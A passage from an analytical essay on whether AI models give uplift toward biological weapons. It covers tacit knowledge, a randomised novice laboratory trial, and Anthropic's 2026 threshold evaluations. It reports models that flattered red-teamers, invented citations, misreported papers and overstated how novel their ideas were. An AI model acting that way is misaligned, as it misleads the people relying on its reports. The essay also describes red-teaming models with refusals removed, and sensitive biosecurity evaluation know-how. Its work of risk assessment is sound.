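So the company treats recombination as a reason for strong safeguards, but not as novelty. This is defensible as long as a competent specialist would reach the same conclusions after enough reading. But the proof about unit distances was also largely recombination, and specialists had failed to find it for 80 years. A model that could do the same in biology would presumably belong above the upper threshold, even though the findings it combined would be just as public.

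### Is it only faster reading?

There is a reasonable case that combining public findings is "only faster reading". Anyone who had read both of the literatures Swanson connected could have drawn his conclusion, and many such conclusions would probably count as obvious to a skilled person under patent law. In *Toward discovery support systems* (1996), Gordon and Lindsay reproduced his fish-oil discovery using statistics on how often words appeared in medical records. If word counts are enough to make such a discovery, a language model hardly seems to add a dangerous new ability.

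But Gordon and Lindsay knew there was a connection to find. Swanson had to pick one promising pair from an enormous number, which is most of the work. In the earlier example, 1,000 specialties formed about 500,000 pairs. If a specialist needed one working day to check each pair for a useful connection, checking them all would take 2,000 years at 250 working days a year. If a model needed ten minutes per pair, a thousand copies could finish in under four days. These times are invented, but they show how speed can determine whether anyone does the search at all.

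"Faster reading" may accurately describe how a model combines public findings, but that is not necessarily reassuring, because the slowness of reading protected people. The U.S. Supreme Court made much the same point about criminal records scattered among courthouses, which needed no interpretation once someone had collected them.

Scattered scientific findings do need interpretation, and this is the sceptics' best remaining argument. If one pair in a hundred looked promising, the search would produce 5,000 candidates, most of them probably wrong. Somebody would have to choose among them, and the experts found Mythos Preview poor at that kind of choice. A specialist could discard the bad candidates quickly, but a novice might spend months on one because they couldn't tell that a confident, well-written argument was mistaken.

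The evidence from April 2026 suggests that models had taken over much of the reading but less of the judgement. Stronger models have appeared since, and judgement is one of the things developers are trying hardest to improve. A developer could track progress safely with harmless puzzles like Swanson's. It would choose connections that researchers had confirmed only after a model's training ended, mix them with plausible false ones, and measure how well novices and experts picked out the true ones with and without the model. This would estimate uplift without requiring anyone to decide whether a conclusion was new.

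Even a correct conclusion would be only a hypothesis until it was tested. Swanson could infer from published papers that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, but a clinical team had to test it in 32 patients to find out whether it did.

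## Practical skill that is not written down

Running a clinical trial takes skills that nobody learns from articles alone, as does most laboratory work. Sceptics about AI and biological weapons rely heavily on this point. If an attacker's main problem is a lack of practical skill, a model that supplies only text doesn't solve it, whether the text is old or new. The importance of test case (c), coaching a novice through known laboratory work, depends on whether the sceptics are right.

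### What tacit knowledge is

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) quotes his summary, "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people who can ride a bicycle cannot explain how they stay upright, and nobody learns to ride by reading an explanation.

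A later definition, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, describes tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The difference between "has not been" and "cannot be" matters for AI because a model might still work out what experts never bothered to write down, or pick it up from a passing remark. But a model that communicates in words can't pass on knowledge that nobody can put into words.

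The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, describes them roughly as follows:

- **Relational** knowledge is unwritten for no deep reason. Experts may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that a newcomer lacks it. In the 1970s Collins studied scientists who were learning to build a new type of laser, and much of what they had to learn from one another was of this kind.
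- **Somatic** knowledge is what a body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks that science could in principle describe it, although reading the description would not make anyone a cyclist.
- **Collective** knowledge comes from belonging to a community. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but deciding whether a loaf is good enough depends on standards that people share. Collins does not expect anyone to make this kind explicit "as far as we can foresee".

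A model is most likely to supply relational knowledge. Practical tips are scattered through theses, manuals and online forums, and a model can produce the right one when a user gets stuck. It can help only indirectly with somatic knowledge. A model that accepts photographs might detect a visible problem, but the user still needs hands-on practice. Collective knowledge is harder to judge. Collins was writing before today's language models, which were trained on an enormous amount of conversation among experts, and it is unclear how much of the experts' judgement they acquired from it.

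Collins also points out that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the learner. When a novice fails at an experiment, it can therefore be hard to tell whether the novice lacked manual skill or a fact.

### What happened in weapons programmes

In the best-known historical argument, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that weapons design depends heavily on knowledge held by people rather than documents. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and a country that wanted them back would have to repeat something like the original process of invention.

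Mackenzie and Spinardi's main evidence is how long it took to copy a known design. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper article about the research, recounts that the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb in June 1945. The Soviet Union had some of Europe's best physicists, and Stalin gave the project top priority, but the copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the first bomb. Dennis adds that when the United States opened a second weapons laboratory in 1952, its designers had access to everything the first one had written down, but their first two tests failed.

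None of these cases isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union also had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, and the second American laboratory was deliberately trying unfamiliar designs. Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes a secret American experiment that also suggests tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier. Three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons managed to design one using only unclassified information. However, they did not have to build it, and building is where tacit knowledge should matter most.

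Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on. That is a weaker claim than sceptics sometimes make, but delay gives anyone trying to detect the programme more time to do so.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University is the leading advocate of the historical argument for biology. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes two Soviet weapons that one institute designed and other facilities had to produce. The facilities received extensive instructions and samples but could not produce the weapons until the designers came to help in person. One of them took five years.

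She argues that a team also has knowledge that no single member fully possesses and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Secret programmes struggle especially to build this knowledge because the precautions that hide them also hinder learning. She thinks AI changes little of this. Novices can't tell whether a model's advice is correct, and even perfect instructions don't give them laboratory skills or show them how to adapt a method to local conditions. Experts can make better use of a model, but they still have to test its suggestions.

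The Soviet cases are strong evidence that written instructions can be insufficient even for trained staff. They are weaker evidence about a lone attacker, who would have far fewer resources but might also attempt something much less ambitious than industrial production. The barrier can also fall over time as equipment replaces some tacit skills. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a standard technique for copying DNA. In the 1980s, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, and now laboratories buy a machine that does it.

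### The case that assessments overrate the barrier

The RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge. It begins with a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no formal scientific training, learned largely from the internet, and worked through one practical problem after another. Brent and McKelvey think his work was at least as complex as the laboratory work that worries them.

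They then break practical skill into elements that a model could describe in words. To test this, they talked with three models from 2024 about producing a known virus, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person, and that assessments that count on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security.

Part of this argument depends on how tacit knowledge is defined. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, Brent and McKelvey treat knowledge as no longer tacit once someone has put it into words. That definition works well for what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, but less well for somatic tacit knowledge, because a learner given a good description of a movement still can't perform it.

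The Norwegian case is also a single success, and it does not show how many people tried something similar and gave up. He succeeded without a language model. If the internet and persistence were enough for him, the case suggests that the barrier was already low, which leaves less for a model to add. In the conversations, Brent and McKelvey knew what to ask and could check the answers, whereas a novice might ask a vague question and believe a wrong reply.

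Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, take a position between the two sides in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it. Running a full procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real obstacle for novices, but they think the simplest forms of misuse would not require it.

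Their view also implies a limit on what coaching can do. A model can't add much when people can learn a skill in a few weeks from free videos, or when they can learn it only by working beside an expert. Coaching matters most for knowledge between these extremes, which someone could put into words but a novice would not find or know to look for. Only testing can show how much of laboratory work falls into that middle group.

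### Tests of troubleshooting

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025, is the best-known attempt to measure this middle group. According to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed it to test how well models can give practical help when virology experiments go wrong.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a question format in which the person or model must pick out all the true statements from a list of four to ten. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right once in 16 attempts and a ten-statement question right about once in a thousand.

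In 2025 the leading model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on the test, even on questions within their own specialities. Anthropic reports that its Claude models went from below expert level to comfortably above it within a year. These results support part of Brent and McKelvey's case. Much of what virologists learn through experience can evidently be put into words, since the test consists of words and some images, and a model can do well on it without laboratory experience.

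Newer tests look less like exams, and even the strongest models struggle with at least one of them. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests models on 20 real decisions from drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. Each model received the records available at the time and had to say what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent, while the weakest of the five models met 18.4 per cent. The models were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, but a novice, unlike an expert, probably could not supply such hints.

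This was a small test, and each model attempted each task only once. The criteria also followed the laboratory's own decisions, so a sensible alternative could have lost marks. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced its own test, with 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that existing tests often use images chosen for scientific papers, which may be much clearer than what people see at the bench.

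### The trial in a real laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest published test of whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI, while the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

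The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks represented the main stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The graders did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Before the trial, the researchers assumed that models would roughly double the success rate, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters expected a similar increase.

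| Measure | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Core sequence, panel's forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Core sequence, actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Growing cells, actual result | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The group with models did worse on the core sequence by one person, which means very little. They did better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner. That difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less reliable because those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

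The group with AI models also made progress that the success rates did not capture. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and this group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that combined results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made people about 1.3 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35 times.

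Among 1,000 similar novices, about 66 would succeed at the internet-only rate of 6.6 per cent. With model access, the central estimate is about 87, with a range of about 46 to 155. The trial is therefore compatible with models somewhat reducing the number who succeed, making no difference, or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

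More than half of the beginners in the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although the researchers had expected this task to be difficult because it depends on tacit skills. Similarly, all eight people in a 2024 Anthropic pilot did surprisingly well at basic laboratory tasks, whether or not they had Claude. But only five of the 76 people in the internet-only group completed the whole core sequence. By the bound on uplift from the discussion of public information, a model could have raised the success rate by at most 45 percentage points for growing cells and 93 points for the core sequence. Mid-2025 models achieved very little of that possible increase.

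The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Active Site provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, and the participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But the trial's results may understate the danger in other respects, because the participants could not study outside the sessions and had only four hours of training in using a model.

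### Why good test scores did not become laboratory success

The models in the Active Site trial were from the same generation that had beaten most virologists on the VCT. One explanation is that experts write the test questions, and describing a problem precisely in technical language is part of solving it. Novices may leave out the important detail, accept a wrong answer, or not know what to ask next.

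Zhang and colleagues found evidence for this without any laboratory work. In their trial, which included the VCT, models greatly improved novices' answers, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices did not get the full benefit of the models' ability. In the Active Site trial, 40 per cent of participants with models never uploaded an image, and those who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells.

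Another explanation is that text is a poor way to teach physical skills. Both Active Site groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Experienced scientists seem to have a similar problem. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

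But a reanalysis of the Active Site trial found that physical skill explains less of the result than it first appeared to. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND, concentrating on one task that began with a planning step done entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who reached this step appeared to have done it correctly, but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the lab bench.

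The notebooks told a different story. Many participants had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The chance of success at this task has two parts:

P(success) = P(workable plan) × P(success at the bench, given a workable plan)

For the 60 people, this gives:

12/60 = 29/60 × 12/29 ≈ 0.48 × 0.41

So about half of them failed at the planning step, and the models had often given them incorrect advice. If a better model had given all 60 a workable plan, and they had done as well at the bench as the 29 did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better at bench work.

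The reanalysis complicates both sides of the tacit-knowledge debate. Sceptics can't treat the trial as proof that AI can't make up for a lack of hands-on skill, since part of the problem was bad information, which developers know how to improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. But Brent and McKelvey had judged 2024 models accurate enough to guide a motivated user, and in this trial newer models often misled motivated users on a step that required no laboratory skill.

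Rodriguez and colleagues think future trials with stronger models could find greater uplift. Their corrected figures make that plausible, but the figures come from one task and don't show how many people would succeed at the full sequence.

### What coaching means for the novelty line

A rule that restricted only novelty would let a model coach a novice, because coaching creates no new weapon or method. Yet coaching may be the main way AI changes who can cause harm.

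The main reason is the number of people involved. Peppin and colleagues cited estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to make a biological weapon. Jia and colleagues note that the United States alone awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. If coaching brought 5 per cent of a single year's graduates to the necessary skill level, that would add more than 6,500 people, over a fifth of the existing total. Most would still lack access to materials, and hardly any would want to hurt anyone, but helping a few expert teams could not add skilled people on that scale.

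The evidence so far supports little more than the claim that models may help people with practical skill that is not written down. Models give excellent answers to troubleshooting questions, and novices score much higher on written problems when they can use one. In the laboratory, the best estimate is a modest benefit, though it could be zero. Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, had estimated that expected deaths would rise sevenfold if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack. The trial suggests that models in mid-2025 could not yet reliably coach people through the laboratory work, but it does not test what would happen once they could.

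The trial also doesn't show how coaching would affect N, the number of attempts in the formula for expected harm, because Active Site recruited and paid its participants. But over the eight weeks, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced. If would-be attackers share the first group's belief, more of them might try, even if the models are not very useful.

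Developers can't wait for hands-on trials to settle the question before each release, because by the time the results arrive, customers will have stopped using the models tested. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, after companies had released newer models. Written tests are much faster, but on present evidence they overstate how much a novice gains, so a developer that relies on them will sometimes restrict a model too early.

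## Testing whether models can create new hazards

Active Site could test novices in a laboratory because it had a harmless stand-in for the virus and knew what counted as success. Nobody can run that kind of trial for a new weapon. International agreements prohibit building one to see whether it works, and a successful test could cause a disaster. Evaluators have to use substitutes, such as harmless design problems, plans that exist only on paper, and the opinions of experts who spend a day or two with the model.

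SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* describes a model's dangerous abilities in biology as harder to observe and measure than those in cybersecurity. A tester can have a model attack a test computer and see whether it gets in. In biology, the nearest equivalent is often to ask specialists whether a written plan looks likely to work.

Anthropic has published more of this evidence than most companies. It has judged several models in 2026 against its threshold for novel weapons and found that none crossed it, but its confidence fell sharply in June.

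### Claude Opus 4.6 in February

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February admits that the danger of novel weapons is "inherently difficult to connect to AI capability evaluations". The company had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most to a team developing such a weapon, so it collected general indications. These were the main results for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time:

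| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Creative engineering of harmless biological agents | 0.603 | 0.14 for people with PhDs |
| Six computational biology tasks | Above the lower threshold on all six and the upper one on three | None reported |
| Basic processing of genetic data (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.732 | 0.623 for experts |
| Difficult biological analysis problems | 0.615 | 0.573 for people |
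| Virology planning trial | 5.6 critical failures per plan on average | 1.8 or more rules the ability out |

The model beat people on every automated test that had a human score, and scored more than four times as high as they did on the creative biology test. However, Anthropic calls that test a weak signal because nobody knows what score would correspond to the threshold.

The virology trial had the opposite result. Experts with PhDs used the model to plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Anthropic had decided that an average of at least 1.8 critical failures would show that the model lacked the ability being tested, and the average was about three times that.

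But a virus that someone sets out to reconstruct already exists, so the clearest reassurance about new weapons came from a test on a known hazard. Anthropic can defend this because it considers novel weapons substantially harder to develop than known ones, and a model that fails at the easier task will presumably fail at the harder one. That reasoning no longer applies once a model passes the trial, because passing is weak evidence of whether the model could create anything new.

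Anthropic also hired specialists to red-team Opus 4.6, that is, to probe it for dangerous abilities. They spent two days discussing ideas and designs with the model. They generally found that it helped them research quickly and broadly, but that it didn't consistently offer insights beyond the published literature. It flattered them, invented citations, and struggled to tell valuable ideas from implausible ones. In a separate trial, experts used the model to write reports on new biological methods. Some of the reports worried some reviewers, but no report worried all of them.

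The company concluded that the risk was low, "but with substantial uncertainty". One source of uncertainty was that it had removed some dangerous material from the training data. A sophisticated attacker who stole the model could plausibly undo this with further training, so the tests may have measured a weaker model than the one such an attacker would use.

### Claude Mythos 5 in June

By the time Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5, it had rewritten the threshold to depend on whether a model could replace scarce experts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this among the changes to its policy since February. The June judgement therefore used a different test from the February one, so the two can't be placed on a single scale.

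Anthropic decided Mythos 5 fell short, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team developing a novel biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances. It also thought replacing a world-class expert "may now be possible in a few areas".

The strongest evidence came from an exercise with a beneficial purpose. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, including two of the world's leading experts on closely related subjects, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders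 estimated that plans like these would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

This is striking, but six teams are very few. If expertise had made no difference and the teams had finished in random order, generalists would have taken the top two places on a given measure one time in five:

3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5

So the result doesn't show that generalists with a model are better than specialists with one. More importantly, the exercise couldn't directly show whether the model closed a gap that would otherwise have existed, because every team had the model. A few generalist teams without it would have made the evidence much stronger.

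Two automated tests, developed with Dyno Therapeutics, dealt more directly with design. In one, Mythos 5 studied measurements of RNA sequences and proposed new ones intended to score higher. Dyno had given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the US job market in this field. On average, Mythos 5's best designs scored above the 75th percentile of those people, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human design. The other test used harmless viruses that deliver gene therapy. Mythos 5 had to predict which of 1,000 altered virus shells would assemble correctly, and it had the highest median score of any model tested.

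Dyno had never published the sequences, so leaked answers were less of a problem than in the test of Google's co-scientist. The designs were also new objects in the sense used earlier, and Dyno could score them objectively. However, Anthropic considers success on these tests necessary but far from sufficient for designing dangerous sequences, because a weapon requires many other steps.

The company concluded that the model was still below the threshold because it had two weaknesses. It was good at combining and extending published knowledge, but it rarely produced an approach that reviewers considered genuinely new. Its strategic judgement was also poor. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and carried the plan out anyway, and it failed to account for how small errors add up over a long project. In another trial, five teams used the model to construct catastrophic scenarios, and every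 plan had critical gaps.

Anthropic added that it could not check in a laboratory whether the biological designs from its evaluations would work. The evaluations could therefore overstate the danger if a design that impresses a reviewer would fail in practice, or understate it if a design that looks odd would work.

The company released the model with new biology filters, although it had decided that the model did not cross the line. It rated the risk of catastrophe from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

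### The next two models

In September, Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and scored highest for innovation. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, although specialists kept a modest advantage. For example, the specialists noticed a trade-off between several genes that was missing from the model's output.

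The experts' ratings were harder to interpret. Two chemists thought the model was as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero out of four. Biologists who tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no better than Mythos 5, and some rated it lower, even though it scored slightly higher overall on the automated tests.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 still had its old weaknesses and identified two more. The model almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found. It also presented guesses as firm estimates and made plans without accounting for limits on staff or laboratory space. People who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others left them in their later work. A team without an expert might therefore miss the mistakes, which is a reason to doubt that the model could replace one.

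The November assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 used different problems, including one about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the system card's finding that no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Most participants still said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5.

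Those 15 days can't be meaningfully compared with the 40 to 95 days for Mythos 5 because the tasks were different, so the gap isn't evidence that Anthropic's models became worse. The lack of comparable results also makes it hard to say how quickly the ability is growing, or how close a model is to the line.

The evaluators also found that Mythos 5.2 tended to overestimate how new its ideas were when it had made only minor changes to existing work. A developer therefore can't rely on the model's own judgment of whether it has produced something novel.

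These findings don't show that the model is uncreative in general. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics in pre-release testing. The difference may be because a model can check a mathematical argument while working on it, whereas a biological idea usually has to be tested by experiment. If so, the weakness in biology might shrink quickly once models have regular access to laboratory results.

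### How far to trust these judgements

Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably did not cross the threshold. They were less happy with how Anthropic had reached its decision, which depended heavily on a few people's opinions. Only three chemists rated the model, and they disagreed almost as much as the scale allowed, so replacing one of them could have changed the overall impression considerably.

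The automated tests may also have given the model too few resources. In the RNA task, people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing time and a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. At Fable 5.1's price, that allowance cost about $50. If a specialist in this field earns $150 to $250 an hour, each human attempt cost $300 to $750. A well-funded weapons team would have no reason to limit itself to $50, and more resources may improve the results. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it eight earlier attempts to learn from and raised its limits to 24 hours and two million tokens.

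The red-teamers used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals. Anthropic suspects that this version had somewhat worse judgement than the final model, which the company says modestly reduces its confidence. It also plans to retire an older test in which models design genetic material, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the design would work biologically.

The reviewers' most serious complaint was that nobody independent had checked the conclusion. Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR ten business days of access to assess Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, and published METR's verdict. Outside firms helped run or grade the biological tests, but Anthropic published no independent verdict on whether the model crossed the novel-weapons threshold. An assessor could reach a verdict without building anything, by examining the unpublished evidence and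 questioning Anthropic about it. The reviewers cited SecureBio's work on a recent Risk Report as an example of how this could be done.

Mowshowitz also accepts Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 but wants to know what result would have changed it. Each model improves a little on the last, and each time the company decides that the improvement is not enough. He is not convinced that this method will give warning of a dangerous model. His objection is fair. The virology trial in February at least had a number attached to it, but Anthropic has not said how many generalist teams would have to beat specialists, or by how much, for it to change its decision.

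### Is the threshold biased towards "not crossed"?

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that the problem lies in the threshold itself. A developer needs evidence covering nearly everything from design to deployment to conclude that a model has crossed it, but only one missing or uncertain step to conclude that it hasn't. Some step will always be uncertain because nobody can ethically test the whole process. Developers therefore tend to answer "not crossed", even if everyone involved is honest.

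A simple calculation shows how strong this tendency could be. Suppose a project has k steps, a model really can do all of them, and each test has a probability d of detecting the ability. If the tests are independent and the developer requires a positive result on every step, then:

P(developer concludes "crossed") = d^k

With eight steps and tests that are right 90 per cent of the time, the probability that a fully capable model passes every test is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. The developer would therefore clear a fully capable model more than half the time. These numbers are invented, but adding steps or using less accurate tests makes the problem worse.

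However, the bias depends on who has the burden of proof, so a developer can reverse it. Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached the lower threshold without being certain that they have. Similarly, in the February virology trial, the model had to do badly before the company would rule the ability out. For the upper threshold, Anthropic now seems to want evidence that a model can replace an expert. It has not clearly explained why it should require more proof for the threshold that covers the worse outcome. One plausible reason is its worry in February that restricting every use relevant to novel weapons would seriously hold back beneficial research in the life sciences.

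*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the existing thresholds and adding warning levels below them. Each level would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how long people take to complete a task with the model or how often a human has to correct it. The developer would decide in advance which results lead to stronger safeguards.

This would answer Mowshowitz's question, at least for the lower levels. It would also have made the June decision easier for outsiders to understand. Anthropic chose to expand its safeguards for Mythos 5, though the threshold didn't require it. A company under more commercial pressure could have looked at the same evidence, reached the same verdict and added no safeguards. The numbers would be hard to choose, since a limit on task time, for example, could stop a model that was only good at reading papers. But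 a developer could set a cautious limit and revise it openly, which seems better than having no number.

### What AI has already created in harmless biology

Scientists can better test whether AI systems can create something new with harmless biology, because they can build what a system proposes and find out whether it works. The US National Academies concluded in a 2025 review, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, that AI tools could design fairly simple biological structures such as individual molecules, but that no existing tool could design an entirely new virus.

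Later that year, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using an AI model to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The designs had a close precedent because they were based on a small, very well-studied phage, and bacteriophages are much simpler than most viruses that infect people. The experiment shows how quickly a statement about what AI cannot design may need qualifying, though it doesn't refute the National Academies' conclusion.

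That team used a specialised biological model, so the result is only indirect evidence about general-purpose models such as Claude. But a success rate of about 5 per cent can be good enough for a laboratory that can test hundreds of designs. This affects how we read Anthropic's evidence, because the company considers poor judgement about which ideas will work a disqualifying weakness. It probably is for a novice, but a skilled team with its own laboratory can make up for some of that weakness by testing, and the upper threshold is about skilled teams.

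Researchers can test quickly and clearly whether a phage infects bacteria. Someone developing a weapon would have to solve many problems that have no such test, while hiding the work. Success in harmless biology is therefore good evidence that AI can help create new biological objects, but much weaker evidence that it can help create new hazards.

### Is the ability measurable enough to trigger rules?

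Whether the existing evidence is good enough depends on what the rule does. It is good enough to justify precautions that a developer can adjust or reverse, such as filters and checks on who gets access. Anthropic had a reasonable basis for adding both to Mythos 5 and did not need to settle whether the model could create a new weapon.

A rule with a severe and automatic consequence, such as OpenAI's commitment to halt development at its Critical level, needs more reliable measurements. A decision that large should not depend on which of two or three specialist teams happened to perform well. Replacing one rater or repeating one exercise could reverse the result, and the company making the judgement would usually have a financial interest in one answer.

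Novelty is also the part of the threshold that evaluators measure least well. They can time a task, count the errors in a plan, compare generalists with specialists, and build harmless designs to see how many work. But to decide whether an idea is "genuinely novel", they have to ask experts, who may disagree or may not know the relevant literature.

A developer could rely mainly on the parts that are easier to measure. It could commit in advance to stronger safeguards if generalists using a model matched specialists on several harmless problems and similar generalists without it did not. An independent group could choose the problems, recruit enough teams to make the result stable, and have a laboratory build some of the designs. This would measure whether a model can replace scarce expertise, which is now the criterion for Anthropic's upper threshold, and the graders would not have to decide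 whether any of the ideas were new.

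## Are new hazards worse than known ones?

Even if developers can't measure novelty well, they might be right to treat new hazards more strictly because of how dangerous they could be. Developers and biosecurity researchers give three reasons for doing so:

1. A new hazard could do more damage than anything on record.
2. Vaccines, treatments and official controls mostly deal with agents that people already know about.
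3. Nobody has published the information yet, so withholding it can still work.

Each reason is partly right, but also applies to some known hazards and leaves out how hard a new hazard is to make.

### Could a new hazard be worse than any precedent?

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said the damage "may be even higher" if someone deliberately engineered a weapon to be worse than anything seen so far, including natural pandemics. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by August the company expected such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. It still considered it implausible that a pathogen alone would cause human extinction.

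Pannu and colleagues give a biological reason to expect that pathogens worse than natural ones are possible. Natural pathogens evolve under pressures that tend to favour coexistence with their hosts, because a pathogen that is too deadly may do badly in the long run. They quote a 2006 report by the US National Academies, which warned that this tendency could mislead scientists about what is possible. The report said people could probably engineer agents with virulence "equal to or perhaps far worse than any observed naturally".

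That argument is about what is possible, and it concerns virulence, meaning how badly an agent harms each person it infects. The number of deaths also depends on how far the agent spreads. An engineered agent would keep evolving after release, so the pressures that restrain natural pathogens might eventually affect it too, though perhaps too late to help many people.

A new disease would also have to be extremely deadly to be "worse than any precedent". Anthropic cites estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths, the 1918 flu killed 2 per cent of the world's population, and the Black Death killed 30 per cent of Europe's. Two per cent of the world's population today is about 160 million people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) puts the Black Death's toll at 200 million, near the top of historians' range, and equates it to four billion deaths today.

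An attacker would therefore not need a new hazard to cause a pandemic. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the danger from novices when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. He said they might try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu, Perrigo reports in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. COVID is a known hazard. A more dangerous flu is harder to classify because it would be new but very similar to known flus.

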